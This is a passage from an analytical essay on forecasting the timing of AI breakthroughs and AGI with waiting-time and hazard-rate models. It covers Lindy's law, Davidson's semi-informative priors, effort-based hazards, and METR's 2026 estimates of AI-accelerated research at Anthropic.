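The early rows agree because the wait so far, nine years, is close to the ten-year average wait under the constant rate. Under Lindy's law the hazard is 1/T, which starts at 11% a year and falls as the wait continues. If no such advance had come by 2035, the chance of one in the following five years would be 22% under Lindy's law and still 39% under the constant rate. The choice between the two makes little difference to forecasts up to about 2031, but it matters a lot for estimating the chance of a very long wait. The chance of going another 30 years without such an advance is 23% under Lindy's law and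 5% under the constant rate.

The agreement also depends on when the forecaster makes the calculation. In 2018, a year after the transformer, Lindy's law would have given a 50% chance of another advance of that size within a year and 83% within five, which nobody should have believed. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the similar example of a month-old building. Lindy-style reasoning suggests it will stand for about another month, but people know that buildings usually last for many years. He concludes that this reasoning is sound only when the main reason to expect something to last is that it has lasted so far. After a nine-year wait, Alexander's figures look sensible, but this is partly because they match what people already believed about the pace of research.

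Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait. He accepts that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but argues that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI is gaining researchers unusually fast. He also expects a new paradigm to take effect quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but in his view developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power to try a new idea at full size.

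The choice of start date matters more than any of this. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956. With that start date, Lindy's law gives a median wait of 70 more years for AGI and only a 12.5% chance of it within ten. With the transformer as the start, the law gives a 53% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within ten years. To use that figure for AGI, a forecaster has to believe that one such advance would be enough.

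### Davidson's forecast from the wait alone

Tom Davidson gave the fullest treatment in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He measures the wait from 1956. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but the report remains the most careful account of what we can learn from a long wait.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks how likely this person should have thought it, at the start of 2021, that AGI would be built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no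 more than a human would cost.

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Laplace's rule gives 2021 a chance of 1/66, 2022 a chance of 1/67, and so on. The chance of no success in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. Correcting that early optimism also lowers the later forecast.

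His own framework has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and stands for how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance on the next trial after n failures is:

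1 / (N + n/v)

This is the gamma result in discrete form, with v in the role of a and N in the role of b/a. In Epoch AI's example, a chance that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures with one virtual success (v = 1), but only to 1/110 with ten. An infinite number of virtual successes would bring back the constant-rate model. Davidson rejects that because the forecast for the next year would not change even after 10,000 years of failure. He prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

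His main example uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 1956, one virtual success and yearly trials. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

Very little of the scepticism in that 4.2% comes from the wait. Someone who was certain that the yearly chance was 1/300, and who therefore learned nothing from 64 failures, would have said 5.2%. The comparison for other starting points is:

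| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 if the forecaster learns from 64 failures | AGI by 2036 if the forecaster learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | almost 100% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The longer someone expected to wait for success, the less sixty-four failures should change their forecast. Davidson concludes that the long wait is a good reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but can't by itself justify a probability below 5%. Anyone below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard before work began, or must be using other evidence.

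The result therefore depends heavily on the first-trial probability, and Davidson admits that choosing it is highly subjective. He looked at several reference classes, meaning sets of past cases from which to estimate a rate. Scientific fields have often reached very ambitious goals within decades, so he allowed at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years. That implies a first-trial probability of at least about 1/1000. Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. He counted two in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and set an upper limit of about 1/100 after allowing for faster modern technological progress. He chose 1/300 as a central value.

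The start date matters less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the estimate for a first-trial probability of 1/100 from 9% to 12%. Defining trials by growth in research effort instead of calendar years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and defining them by growth in computing power raises it to 15%.

Davidson then averaged over these versions. For his central estimate, he initially gave 30% weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI had been likely before 2021. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible, and a 20% chance by 2100.

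### Are the years identical trials?

The obvious objection is that research isn't a series of identical trials. The Dartmouth researchers could not have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because the computers and most of the necessary ideas did not exist. Each year's work builds on earlier work, so the chance of success should start near zero and rise. Davidson agrees that assuming identical trials is unrealistic, but argues that it makes little difference to the answer.

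One remedy is to start counting the wait later, for instance in 1966, on the assumption that AGI could not have arrived in the first ten years. Davidson concedes that this is crude, since the true chance would not jump from zero to its full value at once. He also built models in which researchers must complete several tasks, either in any order or one after another. These models give a very low chance of AGI in the early years, but after some decades their estimates come within a factor of two of the simple model's. By then, a forecaster who doesn't know how many tasks remain must allow for the possibility that only one is left.

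In Appendix 12 of the report, Davidson drops the yearly trials and starts from a probability distribution over the total time AGI will take. He argues that three things mostly determine the answer for 2036: how likely early success looked, how fast that probability declines over the following years, and how much probability lies in the distant future. Any reasonable curve that matches on these should give a similar result. When he replaced the curve behind his 4.2% estimate with one that gives every year the same unconditional probability, 1/300, the estimate rose only to 5.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, however, the same change raised the estimate from 8.9% to 16%, close to the factor of two that he gives as his limit.

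Davidson calls the argument inconclusive and lists about a dozen distributions that he did not test properly. The argument also assumes the forecaster knows nothing about how far the field has come. If Davidson's isolated forecaster learned that exactly three independent tasks remained, and that each had resisted 64 years of effort, Laplace's rule would give each task a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, but all three together only a 0.8% chance. Davidson names one exception, a model that singles out 2020 to 2036 as an especially likely or unlikely period, but he thought nobody starting from deep ignorance could justify such a model. That seems right, but a forecaster who can measure progress isn't starting from deep ignorance.

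### What happened to the low estimates

Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems could do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then, the omission has made them look too low. Greenblatt estimates a chance of just under 30% that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. This is a different milestone from Davidson's AGI, but someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure can hardly give AGI by 2036 a chance of 8%, since if automation came by the end of 2028, AI would have eight years of doing all the research on AI.

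Davidson's rule has moved the other way. With 2026 as the 70th failed year, his main example gives a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036, down from 4.2% for the original sixteen years. Most of the fall is due to the shorter period, since the yearly chance has only dropped from 1/364 to 1/370. But the yearly chance can never rise under this rule, because a year in which AI learns to complete large software projects counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens.

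*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) models firms competing to make a discovery without knowing how hard it is. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its rival becomes less likely to win, but also learns that the project may be easier than it had thought. A forecaster can reason the same way about AI. Partial successes raise the estimated rate, just as years without a breakthrough lower it, and there have been many partial successes since 2021.

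A long run of failure can also change the rate itself. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that grow more pessimistic as time passes without a discovery, so they cut their research and may leave the race. With fewer people looking, the discovery becomes less likely in any given year, even if it is no harder than before. A forecaster should therefore lower the expected rate for as long as the cuts last. But years of reduced research are also weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because fewer people were trying to solve it.

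## The view that the rate follows research effort

A thousand researchers will try more ideas in a year than ten will, so some forecasters estimate the chance of a breakthrough per unit of effort instead of per year. Effort here means mainly researchers' time, computing power and work done by AI systems. On this view, a field might have a fixed chance of a breakthrough for every thousand researcher-years, and its chance in a given year changes only with the amount of effort that year.

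The process can still be memoryless if every unit of effort has the same chance of success, because earlier failures don't change the chance that the next unit succeeds. But a large field may do in a month the work that takes a small one ten years, so even if the hazard per unit of effort is constant, the hazard per year rises as the field grows.

### The arithmetic of a changing rate

Write λ(t) for the rate at time t, and cut the coming years into short slices of length Δ. The chance of getting through the slice that starts at time s without a breakthrough is about e^(−λ(s)Δ). Getting through all the slices means multiplying these chances, which adds up the exponents. As the slices shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

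P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

The integral is the expected number of breakthroughs in the period. If λ is constant, the integral equals λt and the formula reduces to the one for the constant-rate model.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows continuously at 20% a year, so that λ(s) = 0.1e^(0.2s). Its integral over five years is 0.5 × (e − 1), or about 0.86, so the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − e^(−0.86), or 58%. If the rate stayed at 0.1, the chance would be 39%.

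| Years from today | Constant rate, λ = 0.1 | Rate starts at 0.1 and grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 34% |
| 5 | 39% | 58% |
| 10 | 63% | 96% |

Growth in research effort cuts the average wait from 10 years to 4.6. It hardly affects the forecast for the coming year, so disagreements about next year are probably about something other than growth. Over ten years it matters a great deal, and it makes the forecast easier to refute, because a decade without a breakthrough has a 37% chance under the constant rate but only a 4% chance under the growing one.

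If five years pass with no breakthrough, the chance of one in the following five rises to 90%, because the rate has grown to 0.27 a year by then. The chance would be the same if a breakthrough had happened the day before, so the wait itself doesn't make one due.

### Ideas that get harder to find

More effort doesn't raise the rate if each unit of effort achieves proportionally less. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as the economy's productivity or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that research productivity across the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, a decline of more than 5% a year, or a halving every 13 years.

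The best-known example is the computer chip. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research workforce grew by about 7% a year, which offset a decline of about 7% a year in what each researcher contributed. The timing of the doublings alone would therefore have suggested a constant rate, even though each doubling required more research effort.

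If effort grows at rate g and its productivity falls at rate d, the breakthrough rate grows at g − d. In the worked example, a 7% annual fall in productivity would reduce growth from 20% to 13% and lower the five-year chance from 58% to 51%. If g and d are equal, the breakthrough rate stays constant, so the constant-rate model gives the right forecast even though it leaves out both trends. Scott Alexander's defence of simple waiting-time forecasts relies on g and d being roughly equal.

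That may sound like a lucky coincidence, but there is a mechanism that could produce it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models progress in some outcome Z, such as the performance of a chip. (This is the economist Benjamin Jones, not Bloom's co-author.) Leaving out the details of how he combines research tasks into a total input R, his equation is:

dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × R

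Here ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. Dividing by Z gives a growth rate of ζ × Z^(φ−1) × R. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last, and growth is steady only when R grows (1 − φ) times as fast as Z. Z's growth tends to settle at the rate that meets this condition, because faster growth brings researchers to the harder problems sooner, which slows them down.

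If a breakthrough is an improvement of some fixed percentage, then in the long run the rate of breakthroughs is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, regardless of how large that effort is. A field that doubles its staff a single time gets a temporary burst of breakthroughs. To double the rate permanently, it has to keep its research effort growing twice as fast.

Alexander's defence suits a field whose research effort grows at a steady pace, and he acknowledges that effort in AI has not. Bloom and his colleagues measured average improvement, most of which comes from ordinary work. Growth per researcher could fall because fields have hired many people to do minor work, even if the largest discoveries are about as hard to make as before.

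### Counting trials in researchers and computing power

Tom Davidson's forecast shows how much the unit of effort can matter. Besides calendar years, he tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Davidson gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036, for low, central and high views of how likely the first trial was to succeed:

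| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He used percentage increases because he had no idea how much effort AGI would take, even to within an order of magnitude. In his model, going from one thousand researcher-years to two thousand gives the field as many trials as going from one million to two million.

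The estimates rise because research effort was growing much faster than the time elapsed since 1956. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036, that time grows from 64 years to 80, an increase of a quarter. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. If total researcher-years grow at that pace too, they increase more than fivefold. He expected computing power to grow faster still, as chips became cheaper and companies spent more. Part of the jump to 15% also comes from a later start date, which gets half the weight in the central figure for computing power and leaves fewer failures to learn from.

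Davidson assumed that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers serving customers as well as developing models, so the two aren't directly comparable, but spending has clearly grown faster than he assumed. Faster growth means trials happen sooner, so success could come earlier, but failures also accumulate earlier. A forecaster who counts trials by computing power has seen many more failures since 2020 than one who counts them by years, and should have lowered their estimate of the chance of success per trial accordingly.

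### From one per decade to one every four to six years

One forum commenter applied the same thinking to Ryan Greenblatt's rough rate of one trend-breaking breakthrough per decade. The commenter assumed this rate reflected the amount of research done between 2010 and 2020, then raised it because many more people now work on machine learning. They then lowered it somewhat because many newcomers have less experience, repeat known work and design weaker experiments. Finally, they raised it again for AI assistance, which lets each researcher run more experiments and may rescue some of the weaker designs. If these changes gradually raise the rate over five years, the commenter expected the next breakthrough in about four to six years instead of eight to twelve.

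The answer amounts to doubling the average rate. The commenter chose that factor by judgment and admitted having no good figures for how many new experiments each researcher runs. The factor is moderate. If the rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows continuously, an average wait of six years requires growth of about 10% a year, and an average wait of four years requires about 28%. The number of people and machines working on AI has probably grown at least that fast.

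The weaker assumption is that breakthroughs keep pace with effort. If productivity in AI research falls by 7% a year, as it did in chip research, effort has to grow by 17% to 35% a year to give the same waits. Greenblatt expects the rate to fall as the field grows. That makes sense for breakthroughs that have to beat the trend, because a larger field also makes the trend steeper, so an advance must be bigger to stand out.

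The starting rate is less certain than any of the adjustments. Even if everyone agreed that the 2010s brought exactly one breakthrough of the right size, the standard 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.0025 to 0.56 a year. The average wait could therefore be anything from two years to four hundred. Doubling the rate only halves the average wait, a much smaller change than that range. "Four to six years" reasonably shows which way growing effort moves the forecast, but it is far too narrow a range for when the breakthrough will come.

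### AI's contribution to AI research

The commenter had to guess how much AI helps researchers. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

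Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computation did not explain the speed-up. The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

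Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would exaggerate the change since.

Anthropic said in its amended S-1 of November 10, 2026, the securities filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already gone further, calling it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

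METR and Anthropic both describe the speed of development, and doubling that speed need not double the rate of breakthroughs. METR's estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, and benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, unlike finding a new research direction. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's report concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

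Faster improvement can also be the delayed effect of an earlier breakthrough. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This one new method sped up progress for a long time. A forecaster who took each later year of fast progress as a sign of more frequent breakthroughs would count the same method several times.

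Bottlenecks offer another reason to keep the two rates apart. Jones's model treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks AI does badly limit the whole. In the extreme case, where no task can substitute for any other, overall research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (γ/C + 1 − γ)

where γ is the share of tasks that AI takes over and C is how many times more cost-effective it is than people at those tasks. If AI does half the tasks and is 12 times as cost-effective at them, research goes 1.85 times as fast. If it became infinitely good at the same half, the factor would be only 2. With weaker bottlenecks the limit is higher. In one intermediate case (θ = −1 in Jones's notation) it is 4.

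This helps explain how Anthropic's staff could tell METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive even though the company as a whole sped up far less. METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) pointed out that AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, and that such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Breakthroughs may depend most on choosing what to try. If AI speeds up everything else, researchers will test their ideas sooner, but they may not have many more good ones.

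Direct counts of discoveries show a clear acceleration in some fields but not in others. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records from before and after the start of 2026. Discoveries of software security flaws had risen sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up as well. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic improvement, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of a chess program and the best proven bound for multiplying matrices.

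The algorithmic records are the closest of these to AI research, and their flatness is evidence against the breakthrough rate having already doubled across the field, but only weak evidence, because AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The security figures also show that a count can rise faster than the importance of what it counts. The more severe categories of flaw generally grew less, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number found.

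If the breakthrough rate has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 a year across the field, the chance of a breakthrough within five years rises from 39% to 63%. If it has doubled only at a company that produced a fifth of the field's breakthroughs, the field's rate is 0.12 a year and the chance is 45%. Current evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth, though it makes a rate that ignores AI's help harder to defend than it was a year ago.

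### Does the hazard peak around 2030?

Some forecasters who accept that the hazard follows effort expect AGI's chance per year to drop if it hasn't arrived by around 2030, give or take a few years. Each year, companies have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train leading models, mostly by spending more. Spending can't keep growing that fast, so growth in computing power should slow around then towards the pace at which chips improve, about 35% a year.

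A slowdown alone doesn't support this conclusion. If each unit of computing power has the same chance of producing a breakthrough, the hazard is proportional to the computing power the field uses. Both would still be rising by 35% a year after the slowdown.

The hazard peaks only if each doubling of computing power has about the same chance of success, as in Davidson's percentage trials. The rate λ is then proportional to the number of doublings per year. Suppose each doubling adds 0.05 to the expected number of breakthroughs. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, so λ = 0.1. Growth of 35% is 0.43 doublings a year, so λ drops to about 0.02. The chance of a breakthrough would be 33% over four years of fast growth and 19% over the ten slower years that follow.

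A forecaster might assign equal chances to each doubling because they believe each advance makes the next one harder, as Bloom's figures for chips suggest, or because they don't know how much computing power is needed, which was Davidson's position. Either reason can justify a peak in the rate of breakthroughs that depend on scale. The case is weaker for breakthroughs that depend on someone having an idea, because the researchers and machines will still be there after spending levels off.

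The latest figures show no slowdown in spending on computing yet. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that this spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's had risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual pace of nearly $40 billion. Another year of fourfold growth would take roughly $100 billion, much of it already under contract. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

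Growth at these rates has to end. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $10 trillion a year in 2030, about a third of the output of the US economy. Total computing capacity grew more slowly than either company's spending, by 2.6 times in a year on Epoch AI's estimate, and no company can outgrow the total supply for long. Growth of 2.6 times is about 1.4 doublings a year, so a forecast for the whole field should have a lower peak and a gentler fall than the example above. Epoch AI's figures cover the past year and don't indicate when the slowdown will come. It could come well before 2030 if investors lose patience.

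Governments or companies could also slow down on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In an effort-based forecast, such a slowdown would lower the hazard directly for as long as it lasted.

AI's own work on AI research could keep effective effort growing quickly after spending levels off, if better algorithms let the same chips do more research each year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The hazard could therefore keep rising through 2030 on flat budgets if AI also contributes to the ideas that breakthroughs need.

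## The view that breakthroughs depend on earlier ones

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, use video sharing to illustrate the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Nobody could have run a video-sharing site over 14.4-kilobit modems. Once home connections were fast enough, Vimeo, Google Video and YouTube all appeared in 2004 and 2005.

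Some forecasters think research breakthroughs work the same way. An idea is nearly impossible before its prerequisites exist and likely soon after, so its hazard starts near zero and rises as they are met. On this view, a year without the breakthrough may still have produced one of its prerequisites, even if nobody noticed at the time.

### Three hidden steps

Suppose a breakthrough needs three steps in a fixed order. Researchers complete each one at a rate of 0.3 a year once they have finished the one before. Each step then takes 3.3 years on average and all three take ten, the same average wait as one breakthrough per decade. The Erlang formula for several breakthroughs in a row also covers steps towards a single one:

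P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−0.3t) × [1 + 0.3t + (0.3t)²/2]

This gives a first-year probability of 1 − 0.741 × 1.345, or about 0.4%, compared with 9.5% in the constant-rate model, because someone would have to complete all three steps within twelve months.

The breakthrough can happen at a given moment only if the first two steps are already complete. The hazard is therefore 0.3 multiplied by the chance that exactly one step remains:

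h(t) = 0.3 × [(0.3t)²/2] / [1 + 0.3t + (0.3t)²/2]

The three terms in the denominator give the relative chances that researchers have completed no steps, one step or two. After ten years without a breakthrough, these terms are 1, 3 and 4.5. The chance that two steps are complete and only the last remains is therefore 4.5/8.5, or 53%, which makes the hazard about 16% a year.

| Years since work began | Chance of arrival by then, constant rate | Chance of arrival by then, three steps | Yearly hazard if still waiting, constant rate | Yearly hazard if still waiting, three steps |
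|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.4% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 39% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 63% | 58% | 10% | 16% |
| 20 | 86% | 94% | 10% | 22% |
| 30 | 95% | 99% | 10% | 24% |

The two models give similar probabilities of a breakthrough in the first decade, but distribute them very differently across its years. After ten years without a breakthrough, the expected remaining wait is 5.3 years with three hidden steps and still ten years with a constant rate. The hazard in the three-step model keeps rising after that, but it can never exceed 30% a year, because the last step is also random.

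All of this assumes that nobody can see the steps. If forecasters can see how many steps remain, knowing how much time has passed doesn't improve their forecast, because the wait for each step is memoryless. The chance of a breakthrough within five years is 19% with three steps left, 44% with two and 78% with one, however long the earlier steps took. If ten years have passed and researchers haven't completed even the first of the three steps, the expected wait is still ten years, whereas a forecaster who knew only that ten years had passed without a breakthrough would expect to wait another 5.3 years.

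### Does past research give a lead?

Economists have argued about the same question since the late 1970s, using models of firms racing for a patent. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) traces the dispute. Glenn Loury in 1979, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980, and Jennifer Reinganum soon afterwards all assumed that the time to a discovery follows an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so a laboratory with twenty years of work behind it is no more likely to win than a newcomer with the same budget.

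A model can let a firm get ahead by dividing the project into stages. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) studies a race with two firms and two stages. The firm that finishes the first stage spends more than its rival because it is now closer to the prize, and both spend more if the rival catches up. Doraszelski points out that such races are still memoryless within each stage, as in the example with three visible steps. In these models, a firm that falls behind also tends to fall further behind, whereas real firms often work harder to catch up. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003.

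Doraszelski gives each firm a stock of knowledge z, which grows with its current research effort u and decays at a rate δ as people forget or leave. The firm's hazard h depends on both effort and knowledge:

dz/dt = u − δz

h = a × u + c × z^ψ

The constants a and c set how much current effort and past knowledge contribute to the hazard, and ψ determines whether each extra unit of knowledge adds less than the last, the same or more. When c is zero, the model reduces to the memoryless race. The stock can also represent experiments still running, such as slow-growing bacterial cultures. Past effort then raises the hazard because some of its results haven't arrived yet.

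When accumulated knowledge contributes to a breakthrough, a head start helps. In one simulation with ψ = 1, one firm begins with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the other begins with none. The first firm wins 72% of the time, compared with 50% in a memoryless race. The leader can spend less because its past work still helps, while the laggard spends more throughout, so the gap narrows but does not close before the race ends. If ψ is 2, so that knowledge brings increasing returns, the laggard may spend less than the leader until it has built up enough knowledge.

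Doraszelski cites studies of disk drive and high-end computer makers in which firms behind the leader pushed harder to catch up. That fits his model better than it fits the staged-race models. But this evidence is about how firms spend their money, so it only indirectly supports the idea that past research makes a discovery more likely now, which is the assumption that matters for forecasting.

The same equations can describe a whole field. If the field's effort is steady, its knowledge grows towards u/δ, the level at which forgetting cancels learning. Doraszelski's main examples use a δ of 0.2 a year, which brings knowledge to 86% of that level within ten years. With ψ = 1, the hazard rises for about a decade and then hardly changes. An old field could therefore have a nearly constant hazard even though its past work matters a lot. A field probably loses knowledge more slowly than a firm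 does, because libraries preserve its results while a firm loses staff. With a δ of 0.02 a year, knowledge would take a century to reach 86% of its limit.

### Novelties that trigger novelties

A breakthrough can also be a prerequisite for later ones. Tria and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for something a person might come across, such as an idea or a song. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn, so each novelty makes further novelties possible.

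When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as N^(ν/ρ), where N is the number of draws. If ν is half of ρ, doubling the number of novelties takes four times as many draws. So novelties can become rarer even while they make others possible, because a growing share of draws land on familiar colours. In an older urn model by the mathematician Fred Hoppe, a novelty doesn't make further novelties possible. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that the number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only as the logarithm of N. Going from ten thousand draws to a million multiplies the number of novelties by about 1.5 in Hoppe's urn, and by ten in the urn with triggering if ν is half of ρ.

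In this simple form, triggering adds new colours to the urn but doesn't make them any more likely to be drawn soon. To produce clusters, Tria and colleagues add a second rule that makes each draw more likely to be related to the one before. They compared this version with records of words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia and tags on web content. In all four, related items appeared closer together than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. For instance, plays of songs by the same writer came in bursts.

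This is weak evidence about research. A song counted as a novelty if the listener had not played it before, and someone who discovers a band can play its other songs the same evening. But a scientist who reads about a new method still has to think of a use for it and make it work. The overall rate of novelties also fell over time in all four data sets, but time there is measured in songs or edits rather than years. The rate per year may not fall in a field that is hiring quickly, because the field makes more draws every year.

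A small model with invented numbers shows what clustering would do to a forecast. Suppose breakthroughs arise on their own at 0.05 a year, and each one triggers an average of half a breakthrough more, with a mean delay of two years. The long-run rate is 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, or one per decade again. Just after an isolated breakthrough, the hazard is 0.05 + 0.5/2, or 30% a year. It then falls as the follow-up ideas run out:

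| Years since the last breakthrough | Constant rate | Three hidden steps to the next one | Triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

All three columns average one breakthrough per decade. After a quiet decade, a forecaster who believes in hidden steps should consider the next breakthrough about three times as likely as a forecaster who believes in triggering should. Both think that breakthroughs depend on earlier work, so we can't tell from that belief alone whether a long wait makes the next breakthrough more or less likely, and need to check the historical record of discoveries.

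### One transformer-sized shift away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, mixed several kinds of reasoning about waiting times in a comment on the 2022 update to *The Plan*, his research agenda. He thought deep learning was about one "transformer-level paradigm shift" away from human-level AGI. He was extrapolating: if something improved on the models of the previous two or three years as much as those had improved on pre-transformer models, he expected it to be at least human-level.

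The transformer had arrived about five years into the deep learning wave, sooner than the ten to fifteen years he had expected, and about five more years had passed since. Given those intervals, he thought the next shift was "already very slightly on the late side". He gave AGI a 20% to 30% chance of arriving in roughly five years. If another year or two passed without a shift, he planned to move his forecast considerably towards a much longer wait. He also saw a 5% to 10% chance of a route that needed no shift, in which someone wired many GPT-style systems together.

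A memoryless model is consistent with the first part of this. A milestone can be one breakthrough away, and that breakthrough can come at any time, so Wentworth could reasonably worry that it was imminent. But under this model a breakthrough is never overdue, however long the wait has been. One quick arrival is also poor evidence of a five-year rhythm, because if the average gap is ten years, 39% of gaps last five years or less. Wentworth similarly noted that the transformer had come unusually fast and was only one data point.

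Wentworth's plan to lengthen his forecast is reasonable if the rate of shifts is unknown, though it would be inconsistent with a known constant rate. The size of the change is harder to justify. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, applied to two shifts in ten years, gives a median wait of 4.1 years for the next. After two more years without a shift, the median rises only to 5.0. To justify a much larger increase, a forecaster has to think a shift is especially likely in those two years. Wentworth's reasoning therefore makes most sense if he suspected, without being sure, that shifts came on a rough timetable. He would then grow more confident of a shift as the due date approached, and lengthen his forecast sharply once it had passed.

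The forecast is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as a shift of that size. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, within the two years Wentworth had allowed. In 2026, Scott Alexander still counted the wait from 2017.

### How many ideas are missing?

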